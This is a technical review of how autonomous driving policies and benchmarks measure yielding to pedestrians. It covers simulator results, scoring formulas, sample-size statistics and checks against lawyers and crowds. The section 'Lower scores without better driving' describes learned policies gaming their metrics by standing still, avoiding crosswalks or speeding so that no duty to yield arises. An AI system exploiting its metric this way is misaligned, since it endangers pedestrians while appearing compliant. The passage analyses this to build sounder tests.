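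Li and Okhrin trained the policy in a simulator on 1,300 recorded American traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risk to other road users.

| Version | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR without extra replay of dangerous moments | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| EthicAR without memory of recent moments | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
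| EthicAR, counting only the risk to itself | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Same cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| No cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

EthicAR's risk falls as the limit tightens, and at the strictest limit it is less than half that of the penalty version. This is some evidence for constraints over penalties, but the versions in the second and third rows also had a limit, and at 0.6 they did no better than the penalty version. The limit seems to help only in combination with the other two features. Li and Okhrin also report only one penalty version, so a heavier penalty might have done better.

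With the cost limit set at 1.0, only the full version of EthicAR kept its average cost within the limit during training, so setting a limit did not guarantee that it would be met.

In the cyclist scenario, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road while traffic crowds the oncoming lane. The version with no cost first steers slightly to the side, so it is no longer heading for the cyclist and the time to collision becomes infinite. It then overtakes with very little room. The version without extra replay and the version without memory attempt similar overtakes. EthicAR keeps a respectful distance behind the cyclist, and the risk to others stays at or below 0.1 until the end of the scenario.

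This shows that a limit on risk can produce considerate behaviour without a rule about cyclists. The cost has no term for right of way, so the result does not show that the policy takes priority into account. In another scenario, EthicAR is on the main road and gives way to a right-turning car that should have waited. That was prudent, since two of the other versions collided with the turning car. But because EthicAR yields even when it has priority, its yielding is evidence of caution and not of adherence to right of way.

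The cost can also miss a failure to yield. The program sets the collision probability to zero if the predicted outlines of the two road users never overlap, and it predicts pedestrians and cyclists from their recorded paths with random noise added. If a pedestrian in a recording stopped at the kerb because a driver refused to let her cross, EthicAR could drive past her too with almost no calculated risk. Car C from the earlier example would also score close to zero, because it crosses just after the pedestrian has left its path.

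### Removing the penalty for hitting people

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach a driving policy about danger while relying less on crashes. During training, vision-language models, which relate images to text, score traffic scenes. One model compares a view from above with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. If a detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal in the front camera's image, a larger model describes the danger, for example "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead".

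The scores from both views set the car's target speed, which falls as the scene looks more dangerous. The policy earns points for driving close to the target speed, in the centre of the lane, in the right direction and without swaying. After training, the policy drives without the models.

The team trained it in the CARLA simulator with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. In one experiment, they removed all collision penalties, and hitting a vulnerable road user, which here includes motorcyclists, did not end the episode. They compared the policy with ChatScene-PPO, which earns points for smooth driving, and with VLM-RL, their own earlier method, which uses only the fixed sentences about car accidents. All the figures below come from training, and the last row is the second row divided by the third.

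| | DriveVLM-RL | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vulnerable road users | 476 | 556 | 608 |
| Share of the last 100 episodes with such a collision | 27% | 33% | 34% |
| Average distance per episode | 865 m | 1,390 m | 1,024 m |
| Episodes with such a collision, per km driven | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

None of the policies reliably avoided vulnerable road users. DriveVLM-RL hit the fewest, which is weak evidence that the descriptions helped. Its total had a standard deviation of 176 collisions over three training runs, more than twice its lead over ChatScene-PPO. It also drove the shortest distance. Per kilometre, ChatScene-PPO had fewer episodes with such a collision, but this comparison is crude because one episode can include several collisions.

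The test on new routes is more encouraging. When DriveVLM-RL hit something, its average speed was 0.7 km/h, compared with 3.9 km/h for ChatScene-PPO and 4.6 km/h for VLM-RL. It had apparently braked almost to a stop before impact, even though it had never been penalized for a collision. These figures cover collisions of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about pedestrians.

The experiment provides little evidence about yielding. A lower target speed near a crossing pedestrian might well lead the car to give way, but Huang and colleagues counted collisions, not how often a pedestrian had to wait or jump back. The description "a pedestrian is crossing" also covers both someone on a zebra crossing and someone walking out against a red light. A test of yielding would have to record who had priority in each encounter and who went first.

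### Lower scores without better driving

The simplest way for a policy to avoid violations is not to drive. In the main experiment in *DriveVLM-RL*, one comparison policy, TIRL-SAC, lost a point for each collision and otherwise scored zero, so it could get the best possible score by standing still. On the test routes, it averaged 0.45 km/h and covered 1.5 m per trip. Another, VLM-RM, had no collisions but covered only 3.6 m. Both would score well on a count of right-of-way violations.

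Rewarding progress fixes this, but the policy can then reduce its violations by avoiding places where the rule applies. Suppose a car meets pedestrians at ten crosswalks on a trip and fails to yield 1% of the time, for an average of 0.1 violations a trip. If it switches to a route with one crosswalk, its average falls to 0.01 and it meets the budget from the start of this section, although it treats pedestrians no better. Dividing violations by yielding opportunities shows the lack of improvement, because the rate stays at 1%.

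A policy that chooses its own route can manipulate that rate too. If a car fails at one difficult crosswalk out of ten crosswalks in total, it can add 90 easy ones to its trips and reduce its failure rate from 10% to 1%. Developers can prevent this by assigning the routes, as Huang and colleagues did by picking start and end points at random.

Even on a fixed route, a car can keep a duty from arising. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a British zebra crossing and will step out only if the next car is at least 4 s away. A car 25 m from the crossing at 10 m/s is 2.5 s away, so she stays on the kerb and the legal duty never begins. At 5 m/s it would be 5 s away, so she would step out and the car would have a duty it could breach. If the index uses only the legal trigger, a policy can learn that approaching fast is the most reliable way to avoid violations. Setting the trigger at the moment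 she begins to wait removes this advantage.

A formula's details can also create loopholes. Under the reward of Wang and colleagues, a car already inside another road user's area receives no further penalty for staying there. An index based on time to collision would miss the close overtake in the cyclist scenario, because the car had turned just far enough to make that time infinite. If the scores depend on the car's own sensors, a policy could also score better by failing to detect pedestrians. Developers can avoid this in training by taking the pedestrians' positions from the simulator.

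Huang and colleagues try to prevent one kind of gaming by multiplying the parts of their reward instead of adding them. If the parts were added, a policy could make up for unsafe driving by scoring well on something else, such as speed. Multiplying them makes the whole reward zero when any part is zero. But this only works for behaviour that the reward measures, and theirs has no factor for right of way. A car could fail to yield to a pedestrian and still earn points for staying in the centre of its lane.

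## How are driving systems tested for right-of-way compliance?

Researchers usually compare driving systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of traffic situations and a formula for scoring how each system drives. The traffic can come from recordings or a simulator, and the car can be simulated or real.

### Replay, simulation and real cars in virtual traffic

In the simplest test, the ego vehicle follows a human driver's recorded path. At each moment the planner outputs the path it would take next, and the score depends on how far that path is from the human's. This is an open-loop test because the planner's output never moves the car.

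Open-loop scores are a poor measure of yielding. Suppose the human in the recording stopped for the pedestrian, like car B, and the planner proposes to drive on, like car A. After 3 s the two positions are almost 10 m apart, so the planner scores badly. It would get the same penalty if the human had driven on and the planner had proposed to stop, because the distance would be the same.

In a closed-loop test, the tested vehicle's actions change what happens next. nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities, has two closed-loop modes. In the first, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the second, other vehicles respond to the tested vehicle, using a formula for how drivers follow the car ahead, but everything else is still replayed, according to Motional's *International Teams Advance AV Research in 2023 nuPlan Challenge* (2023).

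A replayed pedestrian can't respond to a car that yields. If she waited at the kerb until the human driver had passed, she will wait just as long when the ego vehicle stops for her. If the ego vehicle is slower than the human driver was, she may walk into its side.

In a fully simulated test, researchers can place a pedestrian anywhere and know exactly who has priority. They can repeat an encounter thousands of times with small changes, but they have to invent the pedestrian's behaviour.

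A third kind of test puts a real car on a closed track and surrounds it with simulated traffic. *OVPD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents data from a Chinese competition in which 20 teams each drove through 15 such scenarios. In one, a pedestrian suddenly steps out from the roadside. In another, the car must yield to pedestrians while turning right.

Such a test can reveal mistakes that come from the vehicle itself. Suppose car B's brakes respond 0.3 s later than its software expects. At 10 m/s the car travels another 3 m, so it stops 1 m past the line instead of 2 m before it, unless it detects the delay and brakes harder. However, the organisers fed the simulated road users directly into the car's computer, so the test can't show whether the car would have detected a real pedestrian.

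### What the common benchmarks score

None of the four widely used benchmarks in the table seems to have a separate score for yielding to pedestrians.

| Benchmark | Type of test | Scores that could reflect a failure to yield to a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | Closed-loop simulation | Collisions |
| nuPlan | Recorded traffic, open and closed loop | At-fault collisions, time to collision |
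| NAVSIM, version 2 | Short simulations of planned trajectories, in recorded scenes and synthetic follow-up scenes | At-fault collisions, time to collision |
| Bench2Drive | Closed-loop simulation in CARLA | CARLA's list of infractions |

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by

1/(1 + Σ *c* × number of infractions),

where *c* is the severity of each kind of infraction. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 1.0, so one such collision halves the score. Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle has a severity of 0.4 and reduces the score by 29%. If a pedestrian has to jump back from the crosswalk, the car loses nothing. Driving much slower than nearby traffic can also cost up to 0.4, so a car that often waits for pedestrians might lose points for it.

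*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) describes Bench2Drive as using CARLA's infraction detectors in a wider range of interactive scenarios, such as cut-ins. Bench2Drive therefore probably also misses cases where a pedestrian jumps back to avoid the car.

nuPlan can catch some of these cases through time to collision. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, list its closed-loop scores. A car fails the time-to-collision test if, at constant speeds, it would hit someone within 0.95 s. This costs it 5 of the 16 points in the weighted part of the score. Car A would fail if the pedestrian walked steadily to the edge of its path before stopping. If she noticed the car half a second earlier and stopped 0.7 m short, it would pass.

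Another 5 of the 16 points depend on how far the car gets compared with the human in the recording. Suppose the human drove past a waiting pedestrian at a steady 10 m/s, but the car gives up 5 s of a 15 s scenario to let her cross. The car covers about two-thirds of the human's distance and loses about a tenth of the weighted score for yielding when the human did not.

According to the Autoware Foundation's documentation, NAVSIM's newer formula adds a score for obeying traffic lights but none for yielding. It also cancels a planner's failure if the human driver in the recording failed in the same way. This is reasonable when a broken-down truck forces everyone across a line, but it also excuses a planner for squeezing past a pedestrian if the human did the same.

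### Obeying the sign and still arriving

Smirnova and colleagues built TrafficSignBench to test traffic rules one at a time. It covers 34 traffic signs in 29 types of scenario, six of which concern priority at junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks. The roads come from maps of Moscow, and a program checks each simulated drive for violations of the sign under test.

The scenarios are designed so that a car can't comply by accident. At a give-way sign, the simulator releases a line of cars on the main road just as the car being tested approaches. At a crosswalk, pedestrians walk at preset times, sometimes in successive groups, and some arrive late, which can reveal whether a car stops once and then sets off without checking again.

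The main score counts a drive as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so a policy can't score well by standing still.

The team tested 17 planners on 5,800 scenarios kept out of the training data. Eight standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of drives, averaged across scenario types. The team then retrained one of them, PlanT-2, on successful drives by planners that had been given the rules explicitly. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3% overall, and was 57.2% in the priority scenarios.

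The standard planners mostly had no access to the signs' rules, so their low scores are not very surprising. But ordinary driving scores did not reveal the problem. Across the eight standard planners and the retrained one, the usual driving score had a rank correlation of −0.20 with the combined success rate, and the planner with the best driving score was not the one that complied best with the rules.

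The combined rate, 72.3%, is still a poor measure of yielding. The retrained planner broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of drives. In another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but never arrived, often because it crashed or left the road. Its compliance at crosswalks was about 81%, among the lowest for any sign, and is a better measure of yielding to pedestrians than the combined rate.

Smirnova and colleagues also removed the signs' meaning from the planner's input. Compliance fell sharply for most signs but didn't change at crosswalks, because the planner's input still included the road markings and the pedestrians. This result doesn't show whether the planner had learned that pedestrians have priority there or only that it should not hit people. A test could distinguish the two by having the same pedestrian make the same movements twice, once when she has priority and once when the car has a green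 light.

### The price of one violation

Most benchmarks combine yielding with other rules, so the result depends on how much a failure to yield costs. ScenicRules, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, uses the order of priority in a rulebook. Each broken rule adds

2^*m*

to the error, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it. Suppose a rulebook has four rules. The ban on collisions is at the top, another rule comes second, and clearance on the left and on the right share the bottom rank. Their weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that has a collision and passes too close on the right gets 2³ + 2⁰ = 9 out of a possible 14.

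Because the penalties are powers of two, breaking a rule adds more to the error than breaking every rule below it. Here the collision adds 8 and the other three rules together add 6. But the error depends only on which rules the car broke, so a clearance violation of 1 cm adds as much as one of 1 m. None of the 19 rules in the full benchmark depends on who has priority, so a failure to yield counts only if the car also collides, comes too close or breaks some other rule.

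Chang and colleagues ran two driving policies through 227 scenarios, with 30 variations of each scenario. The testing program used earlier results to search for variations in which the policies failed. In ordinary scenarios with a pedestrian, the rule-based policy broke at least one rule in 86.4% of runs and the policy trained by reinforcement learning did so in 97.7%. Searching this way is good for finding out what can go wrong, but because it targets failures, the percentages don't estimate how often the policies would break rules in traffic.

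The OVPD competition used a simpler penalty. Each violation, including a failure to yield, took one point off a compliance score of ten. The score for a scenario was

√(efficiency) × (0.5 × safety + 0.3 × comfort + 0.1 × compliance + 0.1 × coordination),

where efficiency is out of 100 and the other scores are out of 10. One failure to yield therefore costs a car that is otherwise perfect 1 point out of 100.

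The efficiency score is 30 points for finishing plus 70 times the expected time divided by the actual time. If a car could finish in the expected 20 s but waits 5 s for a pedestrian, its efficiency score falls to 86 and its overall score to about 93. It loses 7 points overall by waiting, compared with 1 if it doesn't wait. Zhang and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for encouraging cars to rush for gaps, but their own formula also encourages this when the pedestrian avoids the collision. The coordination score doesn't correct this, because it measures the effect on surrounding vehicles and not on pedestrians.

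The published compliance scores also depend heavily on whether teams finished the scenarios. One team completed 40% of the scenarios and had a compliance score of exactly 40 out of 100, which suggests that an unfinished scenario scored zero on every measure. If so, teams lost only about 75 points for violations in the 267 scenarios they completed. The totals also do not separate failures to yield from speeding or illegal parking, but the event log records the type of each violation, so a researcher could count each type separately.

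### Comparing a car with recorded drivers

Engineers at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, compared a controller with human drivers in the same traffic (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*). They took 150 scenarios of about 18.7 s each from recordings by Waymo, another self-driving company, favouring busy scenes. They simulated each scenario twice, once with their controller driving and once with the car repeating the human's recorded path.

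The controller gives much larger penalties to violations of important rules than to violations of minor ones. A separate program graded both drivers on 25 rules, ten times a second. For each rule, the compliance percentage is

100 × (1 − *V*/*T*),

where *V* is the number of time steps in which the rule applied and the driver broke it, and *T* is the number of all time steps.

Two of the 25 rules measure only how closely the car follows the human driver's path. One counts a violation whenever the car is more than 2.4 m from where the human was at that moment. The human scores 100% on these two rules by definition.

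Such rules can penalise a controller for yielding. Suppose the human in the recording drove like car A and the controller brakes like car B. After about 1.5 s, the controller is 2.4 m behind the human's position, and every later step in which it stays that far behind counts as a violation.

Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore report these two rules separately from 16 rules on safety and traffic law. The remaining seven mostly concern comfort and smooth control.

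| Driver | 16 safety and traffic rules | 2 resemblance rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 93.7% | 100% |
| Torc controller | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Planner that chooses among 15 candidate policies | 91.5% | 67.9% |
| Simple reactive controller | 91.8% | 33.0% |

When all 25 rules were averaged, the Torc controller did worse than the human in 44 scenarios and better in 32. On the 16 rules left after excluding the resemblance rules, it did worse in 30 and better in 34. The resemblance rules should be scored separately, because a score for lawful driving shouldn't depend on which lawful path a particular person took. Despite the similar averages, the controller left the drivable surface and broke the speed limit more often than the humans did.

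The humans scored 93.5% on the crosswalk rule and the controller scored 93.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The controller had no instruction about yielding at crosswalks. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that when it did well on a rule it was never given, either the rule seldom applied or the controller satisfied it as a side effect of following other rules.

### Which moments count?

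The compliance percentage can be misleading because it depends on which time steps are counted. Suppose a scenario has 200 time steps, a pedestrian is on the crosswalk for 10 of them, and the car fails to yield in all 10. Compliance is 95% when averaged over all the steps, but 0% when averaged over only the steps in which the rule applied.

Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that drivers score high almost automatically on a rule that rarely applies. They defend the percentage as a way to compare two drivers in the same scene, since the rules apply to both at nearly the same times. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but the 93.5% doesn't measure how often people yielded when the rule applied. The humans broke the rule in 6.5% of all time steps. If it applied in 10% of the steps, they complied in about a third of those, and if it applied in half, they complied in 87% of those.

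Recorded human drivers scored 55% on a rule about keeping clear of things beside the car. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute such low scores largely to dividing by all the steps, but a larger denominator can only raise the percentage. An overly strict threshold is a likelier explanation, and the team recommends recalibrating the thresholds.

Counting only the steps in which a rule applies removes the inflation, but it gives long encounters more weight. A car that waits 30 s for a school group (300 steps) and then cuts off ten pedestrians for one second each (100 steps) complies in 75% of those steps, although it yields at only one of 11 opportunities.

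Counting steps can also favour fast cars. A car breaks Torc's crosswalk rule whenever it moves faster than 2 m/s near a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. If "near" means within 5 m of the line on either side, the three cars would score as follows in a scenario of 187 steps.

| Car | Steps in violation | Compliance over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, which drives straight through | 10 | 94.7% |
| B, which stops | 7 | 96.3% |
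| C, which slows and rolls over the line | 13 | 93.0% |

Car A scores better than car C because it leaves the area sooner. Even car B has violations, because it is still slowing down when it comes within 5 m.

An examiner can avoid all these problems by counting yielding opportunities. Each opportunity counts once, however long it lasts, and the car either yields or doesn't. The examiner can record severity as a separate number, such as the time gap or the robustness. Each of the three cars would then have one opportunity. Car A fails, car B passes, and car C's result depends on the rule being tested.

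The examiner has to decide what counts as one opportunity, and this choice is sometimes arbitrary. Five people crossing together could be one opportunity or five. Counting them as one makes sense if a single decision by the driver affects all of them, but a late arrival who needs the car to keep waiting should probably count separately. The definition should depend on the pedestrians, the road and the signals, and as little as possible on what the car being tested does. Otherwise the car could reduce its number of opportunities by driving in a way that keeps people on the kerb.

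### How many opportunities are enough?

Suppose a car has a true violation rate of *p* per opportunity. The chance that it gets through *n* independent opportunities without a violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good for large *n* but too high for very small *n*, so the table uses the exact formula.

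| Opportunities, all without a violation | Highest violation rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A team in the OVPD competition drove each scenario once and met pedestrians in only a few of them. A car that yielded at all three of its opportunities could still have a true violation rate above 60%. If each of Torc's 150 scenarios had contained exactly one opportunity, a perfect record would have shown only that the rate was probably below 2%.

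TrafficSignBench shows that a small sample can mislead. In the experiment that removed the signs' meaning, Smirnova and colleagues used 20 drives per scenario type, and the retrained planner complied in all 20 crosswalk drives. On the full set of 200, it violated the rule in about 19%. If the true violation rate were 19%, 20 compliant drives out of 20 would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so either the small sample was unrepresentative by chance or the two tests differed in some other way.

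Examiners need more opportunities if the car commits any violations. The bound is about 4.7/*n* with one violation and about 6.3/*n* with two. After one violation, examiners therefore need about 470 opportunities, instead of 300, to show that the car's violation rate is below 1%.

It takes many tests to show that one car violates right-of-way less often than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 1% and 0.5%, an examiner needs to observe each car in about 4,700 situations where it could commit a violation. Researchers usually run far fewer tests than they would need to support many claims that a new driving policy yields better than an old one.

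These calculations assume that the opportunities are independent. The 200 crosswalk drives in TrafficSignBench use 20 stretches of road, with ten variations of each. If the planner either passes or fails all ten variations of each stretch, the 200 drives provide no more information than 20 would. In a simulator with no randomness, repeating the same encounter always gives the same result, so the repeats count as one trial.

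The rate also depends on which encounters the examiner chooses. Torc's team favoured complicated scenes, and Chang and colleagues searched for failures, so neither set represents ordinary driving. To estimate how often a car would fail in a city, an examiner needs a random sample of encounters from that city or has to weight the results by how common each kind of encounter is there.

### Pedestrians who never step back

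These tests all assume that simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) reports that popular simulators usually move other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded traffic, and argues that this misses much of the variety and interaction in real traffic. Pedestrians are at least as hard to simulate as vehicles because they can turn back within a step.

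Unrealistic pedestrians can make a car seem more dangerous than it is. Suppose a car fails to yield at 10 of 100 opportunities. If the simulated pedestrians never stop walking, most of those failures end in collisions. If they step back nine times out of ten, only about one does. The car would score much better in the second case on a benchmark that counts collisions, although it drives the same way in both. Simulated pedestrians that never stop are therefore useful for exposing failures to yield. A benchmark with more realistic pedestrians needs a separate yielding score, or it will miss most of the failures.

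Simulated pedestrians can also make a car seem better than it is. If they step out only when the road is clear, the car is rarely tested. If they always cross at the same pace, a policy can learn to pass just behind them, as car C does, and nobody in the simulation will hesitate or trip. If they never learn that the car always stops, the test won't show what happens when people take advantage of it, as some did with Soni and Fox's slow vehicle.

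Some evidence from simulated vehicles suggests that these choices matter. Hajieghrary and colleagues cite a study in which researchers replaced nuPlan's simple car-following vehicles with ones that had learned to react from data. Planners' scores fell by different amounts, which changed their ranking. In Hajieghrary and colleagues' own test, the other road users followed the same kind of car-following formula, which describes a queue of cars much better than it describes a person deciding whether to cross.

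The available scores for the realism of simulated road users are not designed to measure yielding. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse criticises the score used in a Waymo competition for simulated traffic. The score combines nine measures, but collisions and driving off the road make up half of the total. Simulated road users that rarely crash could therefore score fairly well even if their ordinary behaviour is wrong.

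A better check of the simulated pedestrians used in yielding tests would compare them with recorded ones on behaviour that affects the result, such as how long they wait, what gaps they accept and how often they step back. Until simulated pedestrians pass, examiners could run every encounter with several kinds of pedestrian, including one who never gives way and one who hesitates at the kerb. If a car yields to both, its result depends less on the simulation, but if it yields only to the first, it may be braking to avoid a collision and ignoring the pedestrian's priority.

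## How do we know that an index measures what it should?

When a car scores well on a right-of-way index, either the car yields well or the index misses its failures. Under the protected-box index of Wang and colleagues, car A commits no violation if the pedestrian stops at the edge of its path. Testing car A a thousand times would give a very precise score of zero violations, and it would still be wrong. To test the index itself, an examiner has to compare its results on known drives with independent evidence. There are four ways to do this:

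1. Check whether lawyers or courts agree with the index.
2. Check whether people who watch or experience the manoeuvre agree with it.
3. Check whether it predicts later conflicts or injuries.
4. Construct good and bad behaviour and check whether the index ranks it correctly.

The little evidence so far on pedestrian right of way comes from onlookers and constructed examples. The work with lawyers and legal experts covers motorways and overtaking. No developer of the right-of-way indices described so far reports testing whether their index predicts injuries.

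### Agreement with lawyers

*Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2023) describes the "congruence problem" of making a system judge a drive lawful if and only if a legal expert would. The team worked with a vehicle manufacturer and a law firm to formalise 111 German rules for motorway driving. Legal experts defined the terms in each rule, then the terms in those definitions, until the team reached things it assumed a car could detect. About 62% of the formalised rules were complete. The rest depended on terms the team could define only partly or not at all.

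To deal with vague terms, the team wrote each rule twice, once to detect clear compliance and once to detect clear violations. For example, drivers must "generally" keep enough distance to stop, which allows exceptions such as driving in a convoy. The team counted a short gap as a clear violation only outside a convoy and above 10 m/s. A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s is therefore neither clearly compliant nor clearly in violation.

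A car clearly violates the rule at a British zebra crossing if it cuts in front of a pedestrian, and clearly complies if it waits until she reaches the kerb. Car C crosses the line when she is out of its way but still on the stripes, so an examiner could refer the case to a lawyer instead of having to score it as a violation or as compliance.

A program may still disagree with the lawyers who helped define its terms. Westhofen and colleagues tested rules on simulated scenarios, but they don't report asking lawyers to judge the same scenarios independently. *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to such a check. The researchers asked ordinary drivers and domain experts to assess 40 overtaking manoeuvres under Queensland's rules, and counted how many agreed with their program.

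For pedestrian right of way, an examiner could ask lawyers to judge recordings of crosswalk encounters without seeing the index's results, then compare their judgments with those results. Court decisions are less useful because encounters in which the pedestrian jumps back unhurt rarely reach court.

### Can people check a formula by reading it?

It would be quicker for lawyers to approve the formula itself, but people are bad at working out what a formula allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people specifications in signal temporal logic for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They averaged 45% correct, compared with 33% for guessing. Rewriting the formula as indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference.

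Participants also tended to accept both valid specifications and ones that allowed their team to lose. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The equivalent mistake with a traffic rule is approving a formula that lets a car cut off pedestrians.

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge specifications for a similar game. Some had to draw example paths before answering, with or without feedback on whether the paths met the specification. Neither version of the exercise made a significant difference. Average accuracy was 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

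Traffic lawyers may do better, especially on short rules. But the misplaced brackets in the formula for Rule 170 suggest that experts make such mistakes too. It is safer to ask lawyers to judge particular drives.

### Agreement with onlookers

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, showed 65 people pairs of simulated drives through the same scene and asked which was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs and used them to determine which drive in each pair the crowd preferred. They compared these preferences with a rulebook of 14 rules, which experts had written without seeing the data, and with models trained on the data.

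| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum of violations | 79.1% |
| Random forest, a vote among many decision trees | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

The rulebook did well, considering that the typical annotator matched the crowd only 84% of the time. But an average can hide serious mistakes. One pair compared hitting a pedestrian with hitting a vehicle. The rulebook and 29 of 34 annotators ranked hitting the vehicle as the better option, while the logistic regression and the random forest ranked it as the worse one.

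The disagreements also helped the team find faults in the rules. In one scene, a car changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian who was off the road. This was the better choice under the rulebook, but none of the 14 annotators preferred it, so the required distance may be too large. In another, 33 of 34 annotators preferred a car that passed a pedestrian more closely but much more slowly. This suggests that the required distance should increase more with speed.

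A scene with pedestrians on a crosswalk showed that the rulebook had a rule about yielding to vehicles but none about yielding to pedestrians. The rulebook could still reach 78.9% agreement with onlookers because most of the pairs didn't depend on the missing rule. An index can therefore agree with onlookers on a broad set of scenes and still miss failures to yield to pedestrians at crosswalks.

Chang and colleagues tested their newer rulebook on the same data and got 80.9%. In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. The rulebook ranked an evasive manoeuvre above holding course, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the ego vehicle causes from those that others cause.

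They also showed that two versions of an index can agree with people about equally well for different reasons. In one experiment, they changed how the program classified vehicles as in front of the car or beside it. This changed the preferred drive in 23 pairs, but it changed the rule that decided the preference 251 times. Agreement with the crowd rose by less than one percentage point. An examiner who wants to know whether an index detects failures to yield therefore has to ask people which drive they preferred and why.

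Helou and colleagues required their annotators to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. The annotators watched the drives on video, so none of them had to step back from a car. A test of a right-of-way index should include people who experience the manoeuvre on foot, perhaps in virtual reality, where nobody can be hit.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the law requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but 70% of people think it is more reasonable to drive on. If 15 annotators chosen at random from that population vote, the majority will favour driving on about 95% of the time. With 101 annotators, this is almost certain. Adding annotators reduces the effect of random errors, but it also makes the majority more likely to repeat a mistake that most of them share.

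An index of legal compliance would be wrong if it agreed with this crowd. The London drivers mostly ignored Rule H2, which is only guidance, so common practice can be far from the official rules. If lawyers and onlookers disagree about such an index, the lawyers' judgment should prevail. Onlookers' judgment matters more for an index of courtesy, though drivers shouldn't be the only ones asked.

### Predicting conflicts and injuries

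If an index is supposed to measure danger, crosswalks with more violations should later have more injuries. An examiner could record violations at many crosswalks and compare them with injuries over the following years.

This takes a lot of data because injuries are rare. Suppose 100 crosswalks have a total of 50 injuries in five years, and half of the crosswalks are twice as dangerous as the others. The more dangerous half would have about 33 of the injuries on average, and the examiner would have only about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two halves.

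Busy crosswalks also have more violations and more injuries because more people use them. Dividing by the number of yielding opportunities helps, but a frightening crosswalk can still have few injuries because people avoid it.

Conflicts are more common than injuries, so testing the index against them takes less data, but the examiner has to define conflicts independently of the index. If both depend on the time gap, car C's gap of 0.4 s will count as a violation and a conflict, and the index will seem to predict conflicts perfectly. Hard braking or a pedestrian jumping back would be better evidence of a conflict, provided the index doesn't already use that evidence.

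An index of legal compliance could fail this check and still be valid, since a driver can deny someone right of way without endangering them.

### Constructing good and bad behaviour

*Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (Wenzel and Probst, 2025) tested ten common measures of how well mobile robots behave around people. In its simulation, a robot and a human start 20 m apart, and each has to reach the other's starting point. Each either moves aside early or keeps going straight, which gives four scenarios. The table shows three of the common measures, followed by the two that Wenzel and Probst proposed.

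| Who moves aside | Clearance | Minimum time to collision | Robot's maximum jerk | Conflict intensity | Responsibility (robot, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 m | 0 s | 0 | 10.26 | 0, 0 |
| Only the human | 1.18 m | 3.63 s | 0 | 4.91 | 0, 1 |
| Only the robot | 1.18 m | 3.63 s | 0.88 | 4.91 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 1.54 m | 4.79 s | 0.89 | 3.89 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Clearance and time to collision are the same whether the robot or the human moves aside. Jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, makes a robot that forces the human aside look better, because that robot never has to change course. Some of the ten measures improved when both moved aside, but Wenzel and Probst concluded that none reliably distinguished this from the robot forcing the human out of the way.

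The new measures start from *p*, how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. The conflict potential is

max(0, 1 − *p*/(*s*₁ + *s*₂)),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their radii, treating both as circles. It is 1 if they are heading straight for each other and 0 if they will miss. Conflict intensity is the conflict potential added up over time. Responsibility is the share of the initial conflict potential that each one removes by changing its own motion. (The printed formula would make this negative, but the reported scores are positive.)

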